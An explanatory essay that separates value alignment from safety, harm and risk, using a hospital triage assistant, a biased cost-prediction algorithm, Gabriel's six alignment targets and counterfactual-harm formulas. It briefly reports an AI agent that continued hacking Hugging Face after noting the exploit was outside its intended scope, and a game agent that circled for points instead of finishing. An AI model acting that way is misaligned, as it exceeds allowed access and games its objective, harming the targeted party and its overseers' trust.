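# Value alignment versus safety, harm and risk in the assessment of AI systems

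## Two questions to ask of an AI system, and where they come from

Value alignment is how closely an AI system's goals and behaviour match a stated target, such as its developer's instructions or a written set of values. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to the system's users and anyone else it affects. Assessors of alignment ask whether the system does what the people behind it want, and assessors of safety ask whom it may hurt. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, although people who build and assess AI systems often use the two words interchangeably.

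### A triage assistant in three emergency departments

Triage means sorting patients arriving at a hospital by how urgently they need care. Between May 2021 and April 2023, an American health system introduced an AI assistant for triage in three of its emergency departments. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Staff record each patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems on arrival. The software uses this information to estimate how likely the patient is to need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears in the nurse's workflow within seconds, with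 an explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse can overrule it.

The system seems to have mostly done what the hospitals wanted. The share of visits in the two least urgent levels, which staff can send down a fast track, rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and about 16 of those 19 minutes remained after adjustment for other changes. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space, and revenue rose by $15.4 million between the 180-day periods compared. The figures deserve a little caution because this was a before-and-after comparison and the authors' affiliations include two companies, Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer.

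They also do not specify whom the assistant may hurt. Under-triage, assigning too low a level of urgency, makes a seriously ill person wait. Over-triage, assigning too high a level, can worsen crowding and so harm other patients, according to the review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. A patient can therefore suffer because the software misjudged someone else, even if it judged the first patient correctly.

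According to the company iatroX's summary of the original study, the departments correctly identified 83.1% of critical-care patients after the assistant was introduced, up from 78.8%. A hospital manager can fairly call that progress. An assessor of harm would start with the other 17 in every 100, asking who they were and how the delay affected them. The assessor would also ask about the 3,925 visits, 2.2% of the total, that Levin and colleagues left out of their economic analysis because the patient left before staff had decided what to do.

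Nothing here shows that the triage assistant was unsafe, and the two answers may well have agreed. They differed for the commercial software studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used it to select patients with complex needs for extra help. It ranked patients by their predicted health care costs, and *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a slide presentation on the study, describes those predictions as accurate. But because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the group receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

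Whether this software was aligned depends on its target. It was aligned if the target was to predict costs, but not if the target was to find the people who were going to get sick, which the slides give as the actual goal. The people who missed out on help were just as badly off in either case.

A system can also be misaligned without causing harm. Suppose the developer of the triage assistant wants a one-sentence explanation with each recommendation, and the software writes three sentences. That is misalignment, but no patient is worse off. Even errors in the triage level vary greatly in how much harm they do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests the lowest figure may reflect a stricter, harm-based definition. None of the studies it covers reported a serious adverse event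 attributable to the AI.

### Models, systems and the people around them

Before answering either question, an assessor has to establish what they are assessing. An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components to make something people can use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the European wording, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

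In the triage assistant, the model produces the probabilities. The system also includes the display, the written explanation and the thresholds that convert a probability into a triage level. This matters for harm because moving one threshold changes who waits, even if the model stays the same. The same model making the same mistakes would also do different amounts of damage in a fully staffed department and in one with no free beds.

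*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave its participants short definitions of the parties involved with an AI system, drawing on American and Australian government standards. A developer creates the model or system. A deployer puts it into a product or service, whether for staff inside an organisation or for the public. A user relies on it without changing it much, and an affected stakeholder feels the effects of its outputs indirectly. In the emergency department, the health system is the deployer, the nurse is the user, and the patient is an affected stakeholder who gave the software no instructions and may not know that it exists. With a health chatbot on a phone, the patient is usually also the user. An assessor who checks only whether users got what they asked for will overlook affected stakeholders such as the emergency patient.

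A specification is a precise definition of the behaviour engineers want from a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes two further terms from systems engineering. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. The cost-prediction software would have passed verification against a specification for accurate cost predictions, but it would have failed validation because the health systems needed to find sick people.

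Nobody can write a full specification for a chatbot that has to answer any question. Developers therefore rely on training with human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to be more likely to give the kinds of answers those people preferred. Much of what the developer wants from the model is conveyed through these judgments rather than written rules.

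An evaluation is a test of a model or system under set conditions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports one such test, published in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health as a consumer product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. The researchers presented 60 short case descriptions, written by clinicians and covering 21 areas of medicine, under 16 conditions each, which gave 960 responses. In cases that were emergencies by the study's reference standard, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time.

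That number is alarming, but it measures only answers to written cases. An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying and judging a system's effects on people, groups and society, so it also has to cover what happens after the system answers. People do not always follow software's advice. In one study in the primary care review, 53% of the patients whom a triage tool had classed as emergencies made no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Estimating harm requires knowing how many people consult the tool, how many follow its advice, and what they would have done without it.

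### Where the two vocabularies come from

The concern behind alignment is older than the term. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, gave a lecture in Chicago that *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines work faster than people can follow, he argued, so by the time the operator understands what the machine is doing, it may be too late to stop it. He concluded that if people cannot step in, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

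His examples are still relevant. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner by making bottles he cannot sell. A machine that learned war from a war game achieves victory by the game's scoring at the expense of the country's survival. The factory owner set the wrong purpose and is also the one harmed by it, so correcting the purpose would remove the harm. Examples like this can easily give the impression that a machine with the right purpose is safe.

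Wiener's worry reappeared in research on advanced AI. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes a "strong overlap" between his essay and the themes of that web forum, which has long discussed AI risk. Researchers there and elsewhere came to ask how to build a system so well aligned with its owner's wishes that the owner could safely delegate to it, so safety was part of the problem from the start.

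The concepts of safety, hazard and risk come instead from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a failure can kill people. Engineers in these fields start with the possible injury and work backwards. They list the hazards (potential sources of harm), judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and add protective measures until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. An airliner can go exactly where its pilots steer it and still have a fuel tank that might explode.

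Some of the best-known techniques dealt with hardware, whose parts fail at random but at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures, however, come from the design, and only changing the design removes them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) therefore recommends that assessors of AI build on methods that cover the whole system, such as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, rather than on methods that measure how often parts fail.

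David Scott Krueger's two-part essay, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* and *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, describes how the term "AI safety" came to cover both traditions. Krueger, a professor of AI who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Security Institute, recalls that people who feared AI might cause human extinction adopted the term around 2015. It was broad enough to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and in his view they chose it partly to make their concern look respectable. At about the same time, others in that circle began to use "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its makers or humanity.

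Then language models changed what "alignment" and "safety" meant. GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, could continue a list of fruit names with their French translations, but it did not follow instructions, because it had been trained only to predict the next word. Alignment techniques turned it into a product that anyone could use. "Alignment" became everyday engineering, and for many researchers it now means little more than getting language models to do what people want. "AI safety", meanwhile, gradually became associated with the risk of human extinction again. Krueger quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and comments that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

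This is one participant's memory, and he is not neutral, since he now runs an organisation that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. Still, recent documents fit his account. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define alignment in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Their research agenda explicitly excludes self-driving cars, which had helped to justify the broad meaning of "AI safety". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, labour markets and human autonomy, but drops bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had included. The cost-prediction software, which did harm by any ordinary standard, would fall outside that report's scope.

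People in the field disagree about which term contains the other. *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"* favors the term "alignment" because making an advanced AI safe is only one part of the problem. Krueger thinks alignment is one part of safety. He argues that an aligned AI might serve a company that cares about profit and not about people, and that developers who call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to them. The confusions he lists all make things look better than they are. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the terms separately and warns that a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

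Khlaaf had described this confusion in 2023 from the perspective of safety engineering. She saw AI developers treating a system as safe because it did what it was intended to do. An assessor who made this mistake would check that the cost-prediction software predicted costs accurately, pass it as safe, and leave the sicker patients without help.

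## Value alignment: conformity to a chosen target

An assessor can check a claim that an AI system is aligned only if the claim specifies the system, the target it should match, and the person or group whose target it is. The cost-prediction software matched one target and missed another, so an assessor told only that it was "aligned" would not know which target it matched.

When people call a system aligned, they easily forget to say whose target they mean. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a judgment that depends on whom the system is aligned for, to what degree and by what standard. LaCroix borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means someone who gives an agent a task to do on their behalf. An AI system's principals can include its developer, the company that deploys it and its users,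 and LaCroix also counts the people it affects. A system can do exactly what one group wants, and do so openly, while disadvantaging another, so the same software can be aligned for a hospital's managers but misaligned for its patients.

LaCroix also calls a system misaligned if its principals cannot monitor or verify what it does, even when its objective is perfectly specified. This seems too broad. If nobody can inspect the triage assistant's calculations, the hospital doesn't know whether the assistant matches its target, but it may still match.

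In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow, and 82% used preferences in place of values. They write that the term value alignment "lacks an agreed-upon meaning", and they cite Khlaaf's complaint that researchers confuse safety properties with system requirements, which state what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders.

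These percentages depend on the readers' judgment. Two readers coded each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They found the papers by looking for work that cites four well-known studies of training models on human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample equates values with preferences. The missing definitions are harder to excuse, since a paper about training needs a target too. This vagueness can have practical consequences. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models for access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

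### Six targets for one request

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system could align with, which can lead to six different actions. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant with access to his bank account, "Put my savings into whatever went up most last year." He hopes to buy a flat in two years. He has bought shares three times and sold them each time the price first fell. He enjoys a gamble, and he owes money on a credit card at 25% interest. Half of the savings are an inheritance that belongs to his sister.

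| Target | The system does what… | What the assistant does with the money |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Buys last year's biggest riser, however obscure |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | Buys something likely to grow into a deposit within two years |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Leaves it in a savings account, because he sells whenever prices fall |
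| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | Places a similar bet with lower fees, if he would still want to gamble knowing the odds |
| Interests | is objectively best for the person | Pays off the credit card |
| Values | is morally right, as an individual or society defines it | Gives the sister her half |

A system aligned with instructions may take them too literally. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. Many researchers therefore try to align systems with people's intentions, which requires a system to understand a good deal about language and culture. But people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a system that works much faster than people will often have to act before anyone has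 formed an intention.

A system can observe people's behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. A man who repeatedly sells his shares may fear losses, or he may need the cash each time. Behaviour also reveals little about what people would want in emergencies and other situations they rarely face. Some people prefer things that hurt them or others, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want very little, so a system that gave them what they seem to want would keep them deprived. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers nevertheless rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want.

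Asking what a person would want if they knew all the facts corrects some of their mistakes. But Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, points out that a fully informed person can still want something self-destructive. Some philosophers hold that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree too much about which ends those are for developers to rely on this approach.

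People agree more about interests. Most accept that health, shelter, education and relationships with others make a life go better. But a man who asks his assistant to invest his money may reasonably be annoyed if it pays off his credit card instead. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to promote human flourishing and recognise the danger of paternalism. They would let users decide whether a system should pursue long-term goals for them, so the assistant could pay off the card if the man had asked it to look after his finances in general.

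An action may be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft can be. Gabriel favours a target made of moral principles, partly because principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant built on that principle could follow the man's instruction with his own half of the money and leave his sister's half alone. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use in practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else, so that researchers can ask people about choices they have actually made.

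The sister appears only in the last row of the table because the other five targets concern only the man. An assessor could truthfully report that the assistant was aligned with his instructions even though it gambled away her inheritance.

### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a narrower notion. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. This definition concerns the system's aim, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. Suppose the assistant infers from old messages that the man wants a flat, when he has since decided to start a business, and invests accordingly. It is wrong about what he wants, but it is still trying to do what he wants, so it is aligned in Christiano's sense. The same is true if it buys a fund without knowing that it is about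 to collapse. Teaching the assistant more about markets or about the man would make it more useful but not more aligned.

It isn't clear what "trying" means for a computer program. The goal developers trained it to pursue is an unreliable guide. Evolution, similarly, favoured humans who reproduced, but few people aim to have as many children as possible. The distinction between aim and ability is still useful because failures of each need different remedies. More knowledge will help a well-meaning assistant correct its mistakes, but it may only make an assistant with the wrong aim more effective at pursuing it.

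An assessor who sees a single bad investment can't tell which kind of assistant made it. They need more evidence, such as whether the assistant changes its behaviour when someone points out the error, or whether its errors tend to favour funds that pay its developer a commission. They also have to say whether they are assessing the alignment of the assistant's aims or of its behaviour. If the triage assistant recommends level 4 for a patient who needed level 2, its aim may have been right, but its behaviour still departed from the target.

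### Why the target has to come first

Any target has to be stated before the results are known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that people use "misaligned" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that a system departed from a specified target, whether or not anyone was harmed, and sometimes they mean that it led to harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the word in the first sense when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but carried on. In that sense, the agent would have been just as misaligned if the attack had failed.

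If every harmful outcome counts as misalignment, nobody can test whether a system is aligned. Intentions can't be observed, and "what the user intended" can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have approved of. After something goes wrong, an assessor can nearly always find a sense in which the user didn't intend it. Suppose the assistant buys a sensible fund, as the man asked, and the market then falls by a third. He can honestly say that he never intended to lose money. If that makes the assistant misaligned, then "aligned systems do no harm" is true by definition, and an assessor can't use the label "aligned" to predict what a system will do next.

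Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2000 rather than 2017, when researchers at Google published it. Its developers had asked for a better way to process text. The system was aligned, judged by what they wanted and what anyone knew at the time. Now suppose that by 2030 Transformers have contributed to severe harm to society. If outcomes determine alignment, the system was misaligned in 2000, even though its design, its behaviour and its developers' wishes are unchanged. If Transformers then helped to cure a major disease in 2040, the verdict might have to change again. There is no obvious date at which to stop counting outcomes, and nobody in 2000 could have used this standard to decide whether to switch the system on.

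Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. The comparison also shows that fixing a target early doesn't excuse a careless choice. A person can be negligent by failing to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Likewise, a developer can be at fault for using future costs as a stand-in for illness, even though the software predicted those costs accurately. The remedy is to choose a better target for the next version.

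### Whose values count

Writing a target down in advance doesn't settle whose target it should be. Gabriel starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism, which is that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument. Building that morality into a powerful AI system would impose it on people who reject it.

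Disagreements about values arise even in small technical decisions. Großmann cites a 2016 project to remove bias from language software. The researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to decide which associations were stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. When developers train a model on human feedback, the people who rate its answers make many such decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these raters to judges, who also apply abstract principles to particular cases, and argues that the raters have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Two raters who agree that a chatbot should be honest with a frightened patient and also reassure them may still prefer different answers.

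One could try to add up everyone's views, but this can fail even with three people. Suppose they are ranking what a health chatbot should put first:

- Ana ranks honesty first, then reassurance, then caution.
- Ben ranks reassurance first, then caution, then honesty.
- Chloe ranks caution first, then honesty, then reassurance.

Two of the three prefer honesty to reassurance, two prefer reassurance to caution, and two prefer caution to honesty, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such method can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator.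 The choice of voting method can decide the outcome, and people with different values may want different methods.

Values also change, and AI systems may cause some of the change. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Suppose a chatbot flatters its users for a year and they come to like flattery. It is now better aligned with their current preferences than it was a year ago, although its behavior hasn't changed. An assessor therefore needs to say whose values they are using and from what date. Smart and colleagues report that 53% of the papers they read treated values as fixed, but the people classifying the papers agreed on this question only 51% of the time, so the figure is uncertain.

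### Choosing principles by a fair procedure

One reply is that people who can't agree on values may still agree on a fair way to choose principles. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that neither human intentions nor the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" is an adequate target. They argue that both give too little guidance to a system that deals with many people in many settings, and that both leave out the need to justify its actions to the people affected. They would instead align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. On this view, the man's assistant would owe his sister some consideration even though she never gave it an instruction.

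Gabriel considered several such processes in 2020. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. But rights against being harmed don't give a system a goal, and rights to goods such as health care have less support around the world. Agreement can also be superficial. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

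Another process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. Those behind the veil chose principles that put the worst-off first more often than those who knew their position did, and they more often endorsed their choice on reflection. Considerations of fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. The procedure can therefore be used in practice, but someone who thinks AI should produce the greatest total benefit could object that it favours a rival view.

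Großmann finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but he thinks it only shifts the disagreement to the process itself, since people can also disagree about who should take part, which options they should see and how to combine their answers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suggest that neither experts nor democratic procedures may be enough on their own. They lean towards combining the two, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

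Once people have agreed on principles, someone still has to interpret them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial portion of the comparisons raters make, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. With a language model, many of these choices of interpretation become visible only in the answers it gives after release, so an audit that uses a different set of answers can miss them.

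Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that current methods, including crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on written principles, can justify an AI system's answers to moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. Their paper, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), proposes making AI accountable to the people affected by its decisions, much as public health officials are. People typically have good reason to accept decisions by officials they didn't elect, because democratic institutions oversee those officials and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. Under this arrangement, the man's sister could contest the assistant's purchase and seek her money back, even if the assistant had followed its principles correctly.

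## Harm, hazard and safety

Harm is injury, damage or a setback to interests or rights that someone or something actually suffers. If the man's assistant gambles away his sister's inheritance, she suffers harm whichever target the assistant was aligned with. Safety engineers usually define harm more narrowly. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides the writers of international safety standards, limits it to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment, so the sister's loss might not count.

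The guide also distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it must be acceptable before a system counts as safe.

### From a misread sign to a broken leg

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of software that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. Suppose a self-driving car has this weakness. The hazard exists even while the car is parked in sunshine. The hazardous event occurs one foggy morning, when the software misreads a sign in front of some roadworks and the car carries on at full speed. If nobody is working there that day, no harm follows. If someone is, the car may hit them and break their leg, and that injury is the harm.

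Engineers can break this chain by making the car slow down in any fog, adding a second sensor that detects people, or putting a barrier around the roadworks. These measures can make the car safer without improving the software's reading of signs. Even a car with better software can still be dangerous on a road without barriers.

To draw such a chain, engineers need to know what the system is for and where people will use it. Habli thinks this is difficult but feasible for AI with a specific purpose. It is much harder for general-purpose models, because their developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or setting. A company that builds a product on such a model may know the setting, but it often doesn't have enough access to the model and its training data to judge how likely harm is.

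### Safety and security

The car in the fog has a safety problem because it hurts its surroundings. Its surroundings can also attack the car, for example when someone hacks into its software, and that is a security problem. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. This catches accidents, but not an intruder who changes the message and calculates a new checksum to match. To detect this tampering, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

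Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. Habli similarly treats unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. Classifying cases by intent usually gives the same result as classifying them by the direction of harm, but not always. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write a convincing letter to a pensioner, who then sends him her savings. Judged by direction, this looks like a safety problem, because nobody attacked the chatbot and the victim is someone in its surroundings. For Lin and colleagues it is a security problem, because the harm was intended. They note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use under safety.

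Poor security can make a system unsafe, since an attacker who hijacks a car can crash it. A safety flaw can also help an attacker. For example, a chatbot that relies on any text it is given may give incorrect advice by accident, and a thief can exploit the same flaw to extract private data. An assessor of harm has to consider both accidents and attacks, because a pedestrian's injuries are just as bad whether a misread sign or a hacker caused the crash. The two need different remedies, however, since testing a car in fog does not protect it from hackers.

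### Worse off than otherwise

Harm is easy to identify in the case of the injured worker, but harder when the person might have fared badly without the system, as a seriously ill patient might. The most widely accepted view in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it.

This account has two well-known difficulties, although it sounds obviously right. One is pre-emption, where an action prevents something else from causing the same outcome. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives another example, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp and kills everyone in it just before rebels would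 have killed the same people. The drone surely harmed them, but the account implies that it did not.

The other difficulty is that the simple account treats failing to benefit someone as harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. That conclusion would seem less wrong if Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs at the start of every season. A diner who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Whether someone is harmed seems to depend partly on what they are entitled to expect, which the simple account leaves out.

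Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following the usual procedure. If the default action could have led to a limited number of outcomes, the harm is:

$$h = \sum_{i} p_i \max(0,\; u_i - u)$$

Here $u$ is how well off the person actually is, $u_i$ is how well off they would have been in outcome $i$ of the default action, and $p_i$ is the probability of that outcome, given the circumstances, the action taken and its result. This probability comes from a causal model, which describes how actions lead to outcomes.

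The formula compares what happened to a person with what might have happened to that same person under the default action. Each alternative outcome scores the amount by which it is better than the actual one, or zero if it is worse or equal. The harm is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each alternative would have been for that person. The expected harm of an action, calculated beforehand, is this harm averaged again over the outcomes the action might have.

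Whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm now depends on the default action. If Batman owes Robin nothing, the default is to keep the clubs, so he does no harm by keeping them. For pre-emption, Richens and colleagues use a variant of the formula that follows only some of the causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed, so that she doesn't steal the clubs even in the imagined case where Alice doesn't, and Alice's theft then counts as harm.

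### Two treatments that cure the same number

Richens and colleagues apply the formula to a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, who recover or die as they would have done without it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. They assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Out of 100 patients, one would then expect:

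| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have recovered without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment 2.

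A computer program told to maximise recoveries scores both treatments at 0.8 and so ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments raise the recovery rate by 0.3, but treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The recovery rate reflects only the difference between benefit and harm, so it does not show the harm from treatment 2.

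It isn't obvious that a patient should care which treatment they get, since someone who knows nothing about their own allergies has an 80% chance of recovery either way. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because a death caused by the doctor differs ethically from a death caused by the disease. This reply won't persuade people who think that only the number of survivors matters.

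The expected harm of 0.1 also depends on the assumption about allergies. If everyone with the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 would do no harm in this sense. If they would all have recovered untreated, its expected harm would be 0.2. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases, so an assessor couldn't distinguish them even with a perfect clinical trial that recorded only who recovered, and would also need to know something about why patients die.

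The same problem arises with the triage assistant. Even if the patients before and after its introduction were alike, the rise in correctly identified critical-care patients would be a net gain of 4.3 in every 100. The assistant might have caught 4.3 more patients and missed none whom the nurses would have caught without it, or it might have caught 10 more and missed 5.7 whom the nurses would have caught.

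### Why changing the score may not help

Scoring a death under treatment 2 as worse than a death under treatment 1 would steer the program away from treatment 2 for these patients, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works in every environment. Their theorem covers every "factual" objective, meaning one that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. A program can calculate such an objective from data without a causal model. Scores learned from human feedback on what a system did and how things turned out are included.

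The theorem assumes that the system has at least two actions available besides the default. It also assumes that the outcome matters enough to the person that, in some circumstances, the best outcome of any of the three actions is better for them than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than recover untreated would violate this condition. Finally, the theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

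Given these assumptions, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make maximising it needlessly harmful. The harm is needless because another action would be at least as good for the person on average and have less expected harm. Retraining the system after the change doesn't prevent this.

The proof compares two environments in which each action leads to the same outcomes with the same frequency, but one action does more harm than the other in the first environment and less in the second. A factual objective must rank the two actions the same way in both environments, so its ranking is wrong in at least one. For example, in a new population both treatments might still cure 80% of patients, while treatment 1 now kills some who would have lived and treatment 2 kills only those who would have died anyway. A program with the extra penalty on treatment 2 would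 still choose treatment 1.

This proves that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely. Richens and colleagues write that standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies", but this applies only after certain changes. They propose subtracting expected harm from the score, weighted by how much one wants to avoid harm. This avoids needless harm in any environment, provided that the system has the right causal model. That condition is hard to meet, because one can't identify the right model from outcome data alone.

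Richens and colleagues tested the remedy on a published model of how patients' symptoms respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement. Harm here means only that a patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects aren't counted.

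Avoiding harm also differs from avoiding risk. Suppose Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade. Depending on how risk-averse it is, it either changes the size of her investment or cancels it, because it treats swings in the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the trade, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had left her investment alone.

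### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't actually have led to something even worse.

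"Caused" has a technical meaning here. When asking what would have happened under the alternative, one may hold other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone killed them first. Holding fixed that the rebels did not kill them, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone caused their deaths.

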